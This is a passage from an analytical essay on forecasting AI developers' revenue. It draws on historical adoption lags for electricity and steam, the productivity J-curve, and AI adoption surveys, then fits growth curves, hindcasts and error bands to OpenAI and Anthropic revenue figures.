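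For AI, first use is the least uncertain of the three dates. Anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022, except in countries that blocked it or that OpenAI didn't serve. How much people will use a technology once they have it is harder to forecast. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues put the average intensity of use in developing economies at 53 percent of the level in advanced ones, although mobile networks are an exception.

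Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow a logistic curve once the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. Revenue depends on how much customers use AI as well as how many there are, so a logistic curve that fits the number of AI users well could still fit AI revenue badly.

### Electric motors in American factories

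Electricity is the usual example of a long wait for economic gain. David (1990) used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. In a longer version, David (1989) suggested that observers in 1900 could have said electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

Electric motors drove only about 5 percent of factory machinery around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. The large productivity gains came late. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the output American manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919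 and 1929.

One cause of the delay was the price of electricity, which fell sharply for factories only after about 1914, when large regional power stations took over from small generators in individual plants. A bigger cause was that the old factories still worked. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Scrapping a serviceable building to save some fuel made little sense, so many owners added a few electric motors instead, each turning a section of shaft for a group of machines.

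The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Factories then no longer needed the shafts or the heavy structure that held them up, so they could spread out on a single floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without shutting down the whole plant. Most of these gains required a new factory, and many owners built one in the investment boom of the 1920s.

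Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which left industrial wages 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to economise on labour and keep experienced workers. But productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and the gain was strongest where electrification had gone furthest. The case is good evidence that the need to reorganise can delay the gains from a technology by decades, but weaker evidence that the technology alone will eventually produce them.

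### Steam power in Britain

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2004) estimated in *Steam as a general purpose technology* that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

For most of that time the engines weren't good enough. According to Crafts's 2003 working paper, water power remained cheaper for many purposes, and steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. Even then, steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines needed less than half as much coal for the same work, but textile mills could not use them profitably until better boilers arrived in the 1840s. In 1870, almost half of all steam power was still in mining and cotton.

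The first major railway line opened in 1830, and by 1855 railway capital was worth 30 percent of Britain's yearly output. Crafts finds that railways made their largest contribution to growth relatively quickly, though not at once. A plausible reason is that railway companies were building something new and didn't have to wait for an existing factory to wear out. AI companies that sell an entirely new service may have the same advantage over older firms trying to fit AI into their existing procedures.

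According to Crafts, steam had its major effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity had its major effect about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. He thought computers had been quick by comparison. Information technology was already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. He suggested that the real puzzle was why people had expected so much more from computers.

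Two cases and a partial third are too few to show that the next lag must be 20 years. The causes of the delays are more useful for forecasting than their lengths. For AI, a forecaster can ask whether the product is already good and cheap enough, which steam was not until about 1850, and how much customers have to rebuild before it pays.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. As Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) note in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a major new technology requires a lot of spending on things such as training, new procedures and redesigned products. These are investments because they bring returns for years, but national accounts mostly don't count them as output.

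Suppose that 100 workers produce 100 units of output a year, and then 5 of them stop their normal work to reorganise the firm around a new technology. Measured output falls to 95 units, so productivity seems to fall by 5 percent, although the 5 workers are producing something valuable. Some years later they return to their normal jobs and output rises from 95 to 110 units, so productivity appears to jump by 16 percent. This overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on an investment missing from the statistics. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

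After correcting for hardware and software investments of this kind, the authors estimate that American productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. Their 2018 version gives a gap of 11.3 percent for the end of 2004. If the two estimates are comparable, official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The 2018 paper also found "small but growing" effects for AI, but it came out four years before ChatGPT.

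A technology that follows the J-curve produces costs without gains at first, but so does one that never pays off. Disappointing productivity figures are therefore weak evidence against AI paying off and no evidence for it. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether firms are making the hidden investments and whether they are earning anything from the early ones.

The productivity dip also doesn't have to delay the sellers' revenue. Customers pay for AI while they are still reorganising, just as factories paid for electricity before they had learned to use it well. AI developers could therefore reach a revenue milestone well before the productivity gain appears in national statistics. If the gain never comes, customers will presumably stop paying, so this early revenue is less secure.

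### AI adoption so far

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly compared with earlier technologies. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, introduced a national survey of American adults. In August 2025 the economists found that about 55 percent of those aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up from about 45 percent a year earlier. They compared this with about 20 percent for personal computers three years after the first IBM PC, and 30 percent for the internet at a similar stage.

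Use at work was less common and much less intensive. About 37 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it took up only about 6 percent of all working hours. By workers' own estimates, it saved less than 2 percent of all working hours, and saved time adds to output only if people use it productively.

A smaller share of firms than of workers use AI, partly because most firms are small and partly because employees often use a chatbot without any decision by their employer. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

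If the share of American firms using AI follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, its rise from 18 to 22 percent in eight months implies a growth coefficient of 0.38 a year. This equals q in the worked example above, an ordinary speed for a consumer product. At that rate, half of firms would use AI about three and a half years after the share reached 22 percent, around the start of 2030. The estimate is rough because the ceiling is a guess, and rounding in the two percentages alone allows a range of about two and a half to four and a half years. The share also includes firms that use AI very little.

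### Why user counts don't give revenue

ChatGPT has more users than any other AI product. Altman put the number at 800 million a week in October 2025, and OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion by December 2026, a rise of 50 percent in about 14 months. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026 alone, so most of the revenue growth must have come from something other than additional ChatGPT users.

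Revenue is the number of users multiplied by average revenue per user, which varies enormously. OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion is about $42 a year per weekly user, but that average combines people who pay nothing with companies that pay for every request their software sends. One programmer who runs AI agents all day can bring in more revenue than a thousand casual users. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had a higher run rate than OpenAI, even though it had no product as widely used as ChatGPT.

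User growth alone would also not be enough to take OpenAI's revenue from $50 billion to a trillion dollars a year. That takes 4.3 doublings, but ChatGPT's user count would have doubled only 2.8 times if everyone in the world used it every week. Average revenue per user, counting people in very poor countries, would still have to triple to about $120 a year. A trillion dollars in revenue for one developer therefore depends mostly on heavier use by those who can pay, and adoption curves contain little information about that.

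### Decades or years

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They separate progress in AI models from the development of useful applications, and both from adoption. In their view, the pace of adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, so AI's full economic effects will take decades, as electricity's did. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine, because users and regulators will want evidence that a system is safe.

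They also object to comparisons with the early years of the personal computer. Computers were expensive for households and firms, so owning one was a sign of serious use, whereas trying a chatbot is free. After nearly three years, people were using generative AI for six percent of working hours, which fits their account better than the headline figure that 55 percent of adults use it.

AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because it avoids some of the causes of their delays. Electricity needed power stations, wires and new factories, but AI reaches customers through computers and networks they already own. The technologies in the record that needed the least new equipment from their users, such as the internet and 4G, were also among the fastest to spread. AI does need data centres, but its developers and their partners build those, and customers can adopt it without waiting to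 replace a building.

A less familiar argument is that AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, whereas a dynamo couldn't redesign the factory around it. An AI agent can write the code that connects it to a company's old databases, convert the records and draft the training material, all of which are part of the hidden investment in the J-curve. If so, better models shorten the delay as well as increasing the eventual gain, and AI will pay off sooner than the historical lags suggest.

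How much this helps depends on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose a company needs ten years to reorganise around AI, and 60 percent of that time is technical work. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, the reorganisation takes 4.6 years. Doing that work instantly would save only another seven months, because the other four years are spent negotiating with staff, getting approval from regulators and deciding who is liable for errors. These figures are invented, and the human part could be far smaller for a new company with no old procedures.

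Narayanan and Kapoor seem most convincing about hospitals, governments and other large institutions, where the technology is seldom the only obstacle to adoption. They are less convincing about revenue. A trillion dollars is less than 1 percent of world output, and AI developers could conceivably earn that much from programming and other office work while most of the economy is still reorganising.

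## Fitting a growth curve to AI revenue

Adoption curves leave out how much each customer spends, so most forecasts of AI revenue start from past revenue. The forecaster collects the figures, removes any that don't belong, takes logarithms, picks a start date and a type of curve, extends the curve, and checks whether customers could plausibly pay that much. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the disagreement between forecasts comes from the choices made in these steps.

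### Collecting the figures

Until October 2026, outsiders had to work with run rates that AI companies announced or reporters heard from investors. Anthropic's stock-market filing then supplied accounting figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports yearly revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added figures for the third quarter of 2026.

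Some quarterly figures have to be calculated by subtraction. Revenue was $16,286 million in the first half of 2026, and ABC Color reports $11,555 million for the second quarter, which leaves $4,731 million for the first. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) gives revenue for the second quarter of 2025, and with that figure the series goes back seven quarters.

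| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Growth on previous quarter | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 376 | | First half minus Q2 |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 109% | Filing |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 76% | Filing |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% | Full year minus nine months |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 132% | First half minus Q2 |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% | Filing |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 47% | Nine months minus first half |

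The 2026 growth rates match those that Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) cites from CNBC, so the subtraction seems sound.

Whether a forecaster uses yearly or quarterly revenue affects whether growth appears to be slowing. Revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. If the last quarter of 2026 brings in $20 to $25 billion, revenue for the year will be about twelve times that of 2025. Yearly totals would then show no slowdown, even though quarterly growth fell by two-thirds between the spring and the summer.

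### OpenAI's $70 billion

OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, so its revenue series needs more cleaning. In late September 2026 the press reported a $70 billion run rate, which Mills corrected to $50 billion on 8 October. The higher figure came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's accounting. *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*, a Reuters article in the Straits Times about the Financial Times' report, attributes the attempt to OpenAI's investors. Reuters couldn't confirm the report at the time.

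Eleven days later, Reuters reported, according to Financial Express, that OpenAI was giving investors a figure of $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year. The $70 billion figure had now appeared twice in a month, once for sales under another company's accounting method and once as a goal. Neither belongs in a series of what OpenAI itself counts as revenue.

The evidence for $50 billion in annualized revenue is now fairly strong. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that the company had ended the third quarter close to that level, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Quarterly revenue supports this. It was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, and about $10 billion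 in the third, according to press accounts in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). The third-quarter figure annualizes to $40 billion, but that is an average centred on mid-August. Another six weeks of growth at the same pace brings it to about $49 billion at the end of September.

OpenAI's older, widely reported figure of $40 billion for August was also grossed up, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, which again relays the Financial Times. You and Bye used a figure of that size in their combined total of $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, which was 3.5 times the total at the start of the year. If the 70-to-50 ratio also held in August, OpenAI's own figure was about $29 billion and the combined total was $94 billion, or 3.1 times the starting total.

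### What one wrong figure does to the slope

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line. If revenue R grows by a constant percentage, then

ln R(t) = ln R₀ + b × t

where the slope b is the logarithmic growth per period, and revenue multiplies by e^b each period. The usual way to find b is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points:

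b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

Here yᵢ is the logarithm of revenue at time tᵢ, and t̄ and ȳ are averages.

A small example uses three run rates for OpenAI: $13 billion at the start of August 2025, $24 billion at the end of March 2026 (the company reported $2 billion a month), and the disputed figure for the end of September 2026.

| | With $50 billion | With $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per month | 0.095 | 0.118 |
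| Growth per year | 3.1× | 4.1× |
| Doubling time | 7.3 months | 5.9 months |
| Reaches $1 trillion a year | June 2029 | September 2028 |

The wrong figure brings the milestone forward by about eight months. The same 40 percent error in the March figure would have changed the slope only a tenth as much, because a point's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average date. The latest figure is therefore among the most influential, and people have usually had the least time to check it.

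### Choosing where to start

Growth rates change, so a fit that goes back too far can combine periods with different growth rates. A forecaster who picks the start date by eye can easily choose the one that gives the answer they expected. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) used a statistical test instead. It compared a single exponential model of OpenAI's annualized revenue with a model made of two exponential segments that have different growth rates and meet at a break date.

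Two segments will always fit at least as well as one, since the model can set both growth rates equal. To judge whether the improvement is worth the added complexity, Epoch used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters estimated in the fit, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. The penalty term, k ln n, adds ln n to the BIC for each extra parameter, so a more complicated model has a lower BIC only if it fits substantially better.

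For a least-squares fit with normally distributed errors, the criterion becomes n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n, apart from a constant that is the same for both models. RSS is the sum of squared distances between the points and the curve. The segmented model has two extra parameters, the break date and the second growth rate, so it wins only if

n × ln(RSS₁ / RSS₂) > 2 ln n

where RSS₁ belongs to the single exponential and RSS₂ to the segments. With 10 data points, the segments must cut the squared error by at least 37 percent. With 20 points, 26 percent is enough.

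Epoch's test put the break at the end of 2023. Revenue grew 13.8× a year from March to December 2023 and 3.2× a year from then until August 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3.0 to 3.4. A forecast that missed the break would have been far too high. OpenAI had $2 billion of annualized revenue at the end of 2023, and another 19 months at the earlier rate would have taken it to about $128 billion, but it reached $13 billion.

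The 3.2× trend remained accurate for another year. Extended from August 2025, it gives $50.5 billion for the end of September 2026, almost exactly the corrected figure. A figure of $70 billion would have looked like a sharp acceleration. By the end of November, the trend was too high. It gives $61 billion, but Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI was still at about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook.

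No version of Epoch's test could have predicted this, since both candidate models grow forever, and the BIC only ranks the models a forecaster chooses to compare. It also treats errors in the data as independent, but the errors in leaked revenue figures often aren't, because several outlets may be repeating the same investor document.

In a later comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI began each fit at the date when the company first reported $1 billion of annualized revenue, which allowed it to compare them at the same size. The fits gave growth of 3.4× a year for OpenAI and about 10× for Anthropic, but Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had grown at only 7× a year since July 2025 and might already be slowing. Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, which is faster than both 7× and 10× a year.

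### Whether the curve was bending by August 2026

You and Bye found that the two companies' combined revenue had grown 3.5-fold by August 2026, which is an annual rate of 7.5×, up from 4.7× in 2025. They also saw a possible slowdown within 2026. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, then took around four months to double again. They warned against taking this literally because the dates and amounts were uncertain. Even four months was a shorter doubling time than in 2025.

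The slowdown is clearer in the autumn figures. By the end of October, roughly three months after the $105 billion figure, the two run rates totaled about $131 billion. That is a doubling time of over nine months, or about six months starting from the $94 billion estimate.

You and Bye suggest that growth curves are often a series of stacked S-curves, with each new capability opening a new market that later fills up. This would make a slowdown hard to interpret, since revenue flattens the same way before another surge as before a permanent ceiling. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI's quarterly growth had slowed to 18 percent in the second quarter, which worried investors. Growth then rose to about 49 percent in the third quarter.

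### Two curves for Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's three quarters of 2026 are enough to show how much depends on the type of curve. Revenue was $4.731 billion, $11.555 billion and $16.956 billion, so logarithmic growth was

ln(11.555 / 4.731) = 0.893

ln(16.956 / 11.555) = 0.3835

Suppose first that revenue keeps growing at the latest rate, 47 percent a quarter, or 4.6-fold a year. Annualized revenue is $67.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it must grow by a factor of 1,000 / 67.8 = 14.7 to reach a trillion dollars. Dividing the natural logarithm of 14.7 by that of the quarterly growth factor gives 2.69 / 0.3835 = 7.0 quarters, so annualized revenue would reach a trillion dollars in the second quarter of 2028. Revenue booked over four consecutive quarters would not total a trillion dollars until the end of that year.

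Now suppose that growth keeps slowing as it just did. Logarithmic growth fell from 0.893 to 0.3835, a ratio of

r = 0.3835 / 0.893 = 0.429

If it shrinks by this ratio every quarter, the next values are 0.165, 0.071, 0.030 and so on. These form a geometric series, so the total growth still to come is finite:

0.3835 × r / (1 − r) = 0.289

Revenue therefore rises by another factor of e^0.289 = 1.335 and levels off at 67.8 × 1.335, or about $90 billion a year. This path is a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic curve but approaches its ceiling more gradually.

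| Quarter | Constant growth ($ billion) | Shrinking growth ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 24.9 | 20.0 |
| Q1 2027 | 36.5 | 21.5 |
| Q2 2027 | 53.6 | 22.1 |
| Q3 2027 | 78.6 | 22.4 |
| Q2 2028 | 248 | 22.6 |

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) describes the same two possibilities: Anthropic's revenue may keep growing exponentially, or demand for Claude Code and its other products may be nearly saturated.

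### Why three points can't choose

The Gompertz curve has three parameters (a ceiling, a distance from it and a shrinking ratio), so it can pass exactly through any three points where growth is positive and slowing. Its perfect fit is no evidence for it, because there is no fourth point to test it against. The constant-growth forecast has even less support, because it is a line through only the last two of the three quarters. The BIC can't help choose between them, because a perfect fit has an RSS of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Any three-parameter curve that fit perfectly would therefore score better than any simpler curve that missed a point, whatever the penalty for extra parameters.

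Other curves fit the three points equally well. A logistic curve through them levels off at $78 billion a year, but Anthropic already claimed a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October, so that ceiling is probably too low. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. If it instead kept rising by $5.4 billion every quarter, it would reach a trillion dollars a year in 2037.

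Small changes in the data also change the Gompertz ceiling a lot. If $1 billion of the second quarter's revenue had arrived in the third quarter instead, the ceiling would be $203 billion. With a $2 billion shift, growth would have been almost the same in both quarters and the curve would have effectively no ceiling. A few large contracts or a shortage of computing power could plausibly cause a shift of that size, since 79 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by use.

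Earlier quarters can be used to test the methods. In 2025 Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 109 to 76 to 48 percent, much as it has recently. A Gompertz curve fitted to the last three quarters of 2025 levels off at about $19.5 billion a year, but by the second quarter of 2026 annualized revenue was more than twice that. Assuming growth stayed at 48 percent came closer, but it still gave only $6.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, when actual revenue was $17.0 billion. One failure doesn't show that the Gompertz curve will fail again, but it shows that revenue can surge right after three quarters of slowing growth.

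Anthropic's run rate suggests growth between the two curves. It rose from about $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, or 25 percent in a quarter. Constant growth would have produced a 47 percent rise, and the Gompertz curve 18 percent. At 25 percent a quarter, the run rate would reach a trillion dollars around September 2029. Anthropic's fourth-quarter report will be a better test, because the two curves' predictions for that quarter already differ by nearly $5 billion.

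### Ceilings from outside the data

A forecaster can't determine the ceiling from the revenue figures and has to look for one elsewhere. The loosest limit is the world economy. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 4.6-fold a year, in 2031 it would pass current world output, which is about $110 trillion. You and Bye similarly calculate that the two companies' combined revenue, growing 3× a year, would match the world economy in about six years. They call the extrapolation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast, but it does show that growth must slow before then.

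A revenue ceiling well above the milestone hardly changes the forecast. If Anthropic's revenue follows a logistic curve that starts at the latest growth rate and has a ceiling of $2 trillion, it reaches $1 trillion about four months later than it would with no ceiling. A ceiling of $1.2 trillion delays it by about a year. The forecaster mainly needs to know whether the ceiling is above or below a trillion dollars, and that depends on which budget customers use to pay for AI.

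One candidate is software, on which companies and governments worldwide spend somewhat over $1 trillion a year, by common industry estimates. If AI is one more kind of software, it is practically impossible for a single developer to earn a trillion dollars a year, because it would need nearly all of that spending. Growth would also have to slow soon, because generative AI revenue is already a noticeable fraction of software spending. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that total generative AI revenue, with double counting removed, was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026.

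The potential revenue is far larger if AI can capture part of what employers spend on wages. Anthropic estimates in its filing that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, according to The Tribune. Anthropic has a reason to estimate its market generously because it is about to sell shares, but the order of magnitude is reasonable, since workers of all kinds receive roughly half of world output. AI developers would earn a trillion dollars, or 2.5 percent of $40 trillion, if, for example, AI did a quarter of all knowledge work at a tenth of the human wage.

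No customer will pay more for AI than the work it does is worth, and competition can push the price far below that. The Tribune also reports that the filing cites a forecast by the research firm IDC of $22.5 trillion in economic impact from AI by 2031. That figure would be a poor ceiling because it adds up several years and measures impact on the whole economy, not payments to AI companies.

Customers' budgets also limit growth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This can't continue for long, because a company that spends the equivalent of 1 percent of its payroll on Claude would spend 9 percent after a year and 81 percent after two. According to Financial Express, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 over the same period,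 so new large customers could partly offset slower growth among existing ones.

### Computing supply and prices

AI developers can only sell what they have the chips and electricity to run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. About $70.7 billion of its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. At the same ratio, that would support about $129 billion of revenue, which is less than the $194 billion that constant growth would require over those four quarters but more than the $86 billion that the Gompertz curve would require.

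The estimate is rough because Anthropic can buy more capacity than it has committed to, and the 55 cents includes the cost of training new models, which doesn't have to rise in proportion to sales. But the gap is much larger for a trillion dollars. At 55 cents per dollar, a year of that revenue would need $550 billion of computing, more than the $451.6 billion in total that Anthropic has committed to spend through 2030. To reach the milestone in 2028, the company would have to sign very large new contracts soon or earn far more from each dollar of computing.

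Extrapolating from power capacity gives a similar result for OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that the company had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. Epoch takes 12 gigawatts as an example, which implies growth of 2.5× a year. OpenAI was on track for about $20 billion of annualized revenue at the end of 2025, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. At that ratio, 12 gigawatts would bring in $126 billion a year, and a trillion dollars a year would require 95 gigawatts. If capacity kept growing 2.5× a year after 2027, OpenAI would reach 95 gigawatts in early 2030. Better chips and more efficient models could make the date earlier by raising revenue per gigawatt, but only if prices don't fall just as fast.

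Scarce computing power may also explain Anthropic's slower third quarter. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, mainly, it said, because it bought computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A company with too few customers would have little reason to pay extra for capacity at short notice, so saturation seems less likely, although some of that capacity may have gone to training.

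Price cuts have the opposite effect. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage and no price cuts, growth would have been 52 percent instead of 47, so the cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown. Correcting for them would raise the Gompertz ceiling from $90 billion to about $101 billion.

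Usage wouldn't have been the same, since people use AI more when it's cheaper. Halving the price raises revenue only if usage more than doubles. So far usage has grown fast enough, but competition is increasing. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices on some models, and Semafor describes a price war with Chinese developers. If prices fell by half every year, 4.6-fold revenue growth would require 9.2-fold growth in usage. AI could then take over a large share of knowledge work while its developers' revenue stayed well below a trillion dollars.

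## How wide the error band should be

A straight line through the logarithms of Anthropic's seven quarterly revenue figures accounts for 99 percent of their variation, and a typical quarter lies about 13 percent off the line. The likely error of a forecast is larger than 13 percent, because least squares fitted the line to those seven quarters and not to the one being forecast. Any series that grows 45-fold in six quarters will also look fairly straight on a logarithmic scale, because the growth is so much larger than the fluctuations around it.

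### Testing a method on the past

A hindcast measures forecast error directly. The forecaster goes back to some past date, ignores every later figure, makes a forecast and compares it with what happened, then repeats this from the next date. Here are the results for the same straight line, refitted each time to the earlier quarters only:

| Quarter | Forecast ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) | Error |
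|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 34% too high |
| Q1 2026 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 17% too low |
| Q2 2026 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 31% too low |
| Q3 2026 | 18.7 | 17.0 | 10% too high |

These forecasts typically miss by about 26 percent, twice the scatter around the fitted line, even though they extend only one quarter ahead. Four trials are too few to establish how large the error is, so the best hindcasts pool many series.

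Confidence intervals for past growth can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's growth would have put annualized revenue at $56 to $66 billion by the end of November 2026, above the actual $50 billion or so. The interval covered uncertainty about how fast revenue had grown up to August 2025, but not the chance that growth would change afterwards.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

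On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling is already used up. If N is the current level, K the ceiling and r the growth rate at the very start, the rate is

r × (1 − N/K)

At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has fallen by only a tenth. If r is 0.63 a quarter in logarithmic terms, which is the average of Anthropic's six quarterly growth rates, it would be 0.57 at a tenth of the ceiling. Anthropic's growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.22, so a drop of 0.06 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The average growth rates before and after the drop would differ by two standard errors only with about 100 quarters of data on each side. But a company growing that fast would get from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it in less than four quarters.

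A forecaster can still try to estimate the ceiling, as marketing researchers have done for decades with the Bass model of product adoption. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) notes that the estimated ceiling often lies close to the number of people who had adopted by the last date in the data. It also tracks how the estimates for twelve innovations changed as more data came in. When the observed number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent and the coefficient of imitation fell by about 10 percent.

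Van den Bulte and Lilien tested whether the estimates drifted because the Bass model was wrong for these products. They simulated data from the model itself, and the estimates drifted by about the same amounts. In realistic conditions, the fit could underestimate the ceiling by 20 percent and overestimate imitation by 30 percent, because the early part of the curve contains too little information to determine three parameters. In six cases where they made the model more flexible by adding free parameters, the drift got worse.

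It is less certain which way the estimates drift than that they do. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports opposite patterns depending on the skew of the adoption curve, so a forecaster can't just add 20 percent to every fitted ceiling. But a ceiling just above the latest figure deserves suspicion. The curves fitted to Anthropic's three quarters of 2026 have such ceilings, at $78 and $90 billion, when revenue was already running at $68 billion.

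### Hindcasting rival laws

The largest hindcasts of growth curves come from research on technology costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six proposed laws:

| Law | What the cost depends on |
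|---|---|
| Moore | Time, with an exponential fall |
| Wright | Total production to date |
| Lagged Wright | The same, one year earlier |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and current production |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production |

For each technology and each starting year, the study fitted each law to the earlier data and forecast every later year. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Nordhaus's law fitted past data well, but its extra variable had let it fit chance variation that didn't recur. Its forecasts were so erratic that the study dropped it from the final comparison. The law of Sinclair and colleagues, which also has an extra variable, did worse than Wright's when forecasting many years ahead.

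Wright's and Moore's laws forecast costs almost equally well because total production usually grew exponentially, and then a cost that falls with production also falls exponentially with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared their errors and found that they had the same sign and similar size in the vast majority of cases, so agreement between the two forecasts is only weak evidence that either is right.

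Nagy and colleagues also found that errors in cost forecasts varied about ten times more between technologies than between the six laws they tested. This finding doesn't extend to the choice between exponential growth and an S-curve for revenue, because none of the six laws has a floor or ceiling.

### Farmer and Lafond's formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the error band and tested it on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

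y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average logarithmic growth per period, negative when costs fall, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation s. In a random walk each shock is permanent, because growth continues from wherever the series has ended up. The forecast therefore starts at the latest figure, and the shocks accumulate. In an ordinary fit to a trend line, by contrast, the year after a bad year is expected to be back on the line.

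To estimate μ, the forecaster averages the last m growth rates. The average equals the change in y over the m periods divided by m, so only the first and last figures affect it. A forecast τ periods ahead is the latest y plus τ times the estimated μ, and it can go wrong in two ways:

- The τ future shocks add up, with a combined variance of τs².
- The estimate of μ has a variance of s²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ turns this into τ²s²/m.

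Adding the variances and taking the square root gives the standard error of the forecast, on the logarithmic scale:

s × √(τ + τ²/m)

Most of the forecast error comes from future shocks at short horizons, and from misjudging the growth rate once the horizon (τ) is longer than the historical record (m).

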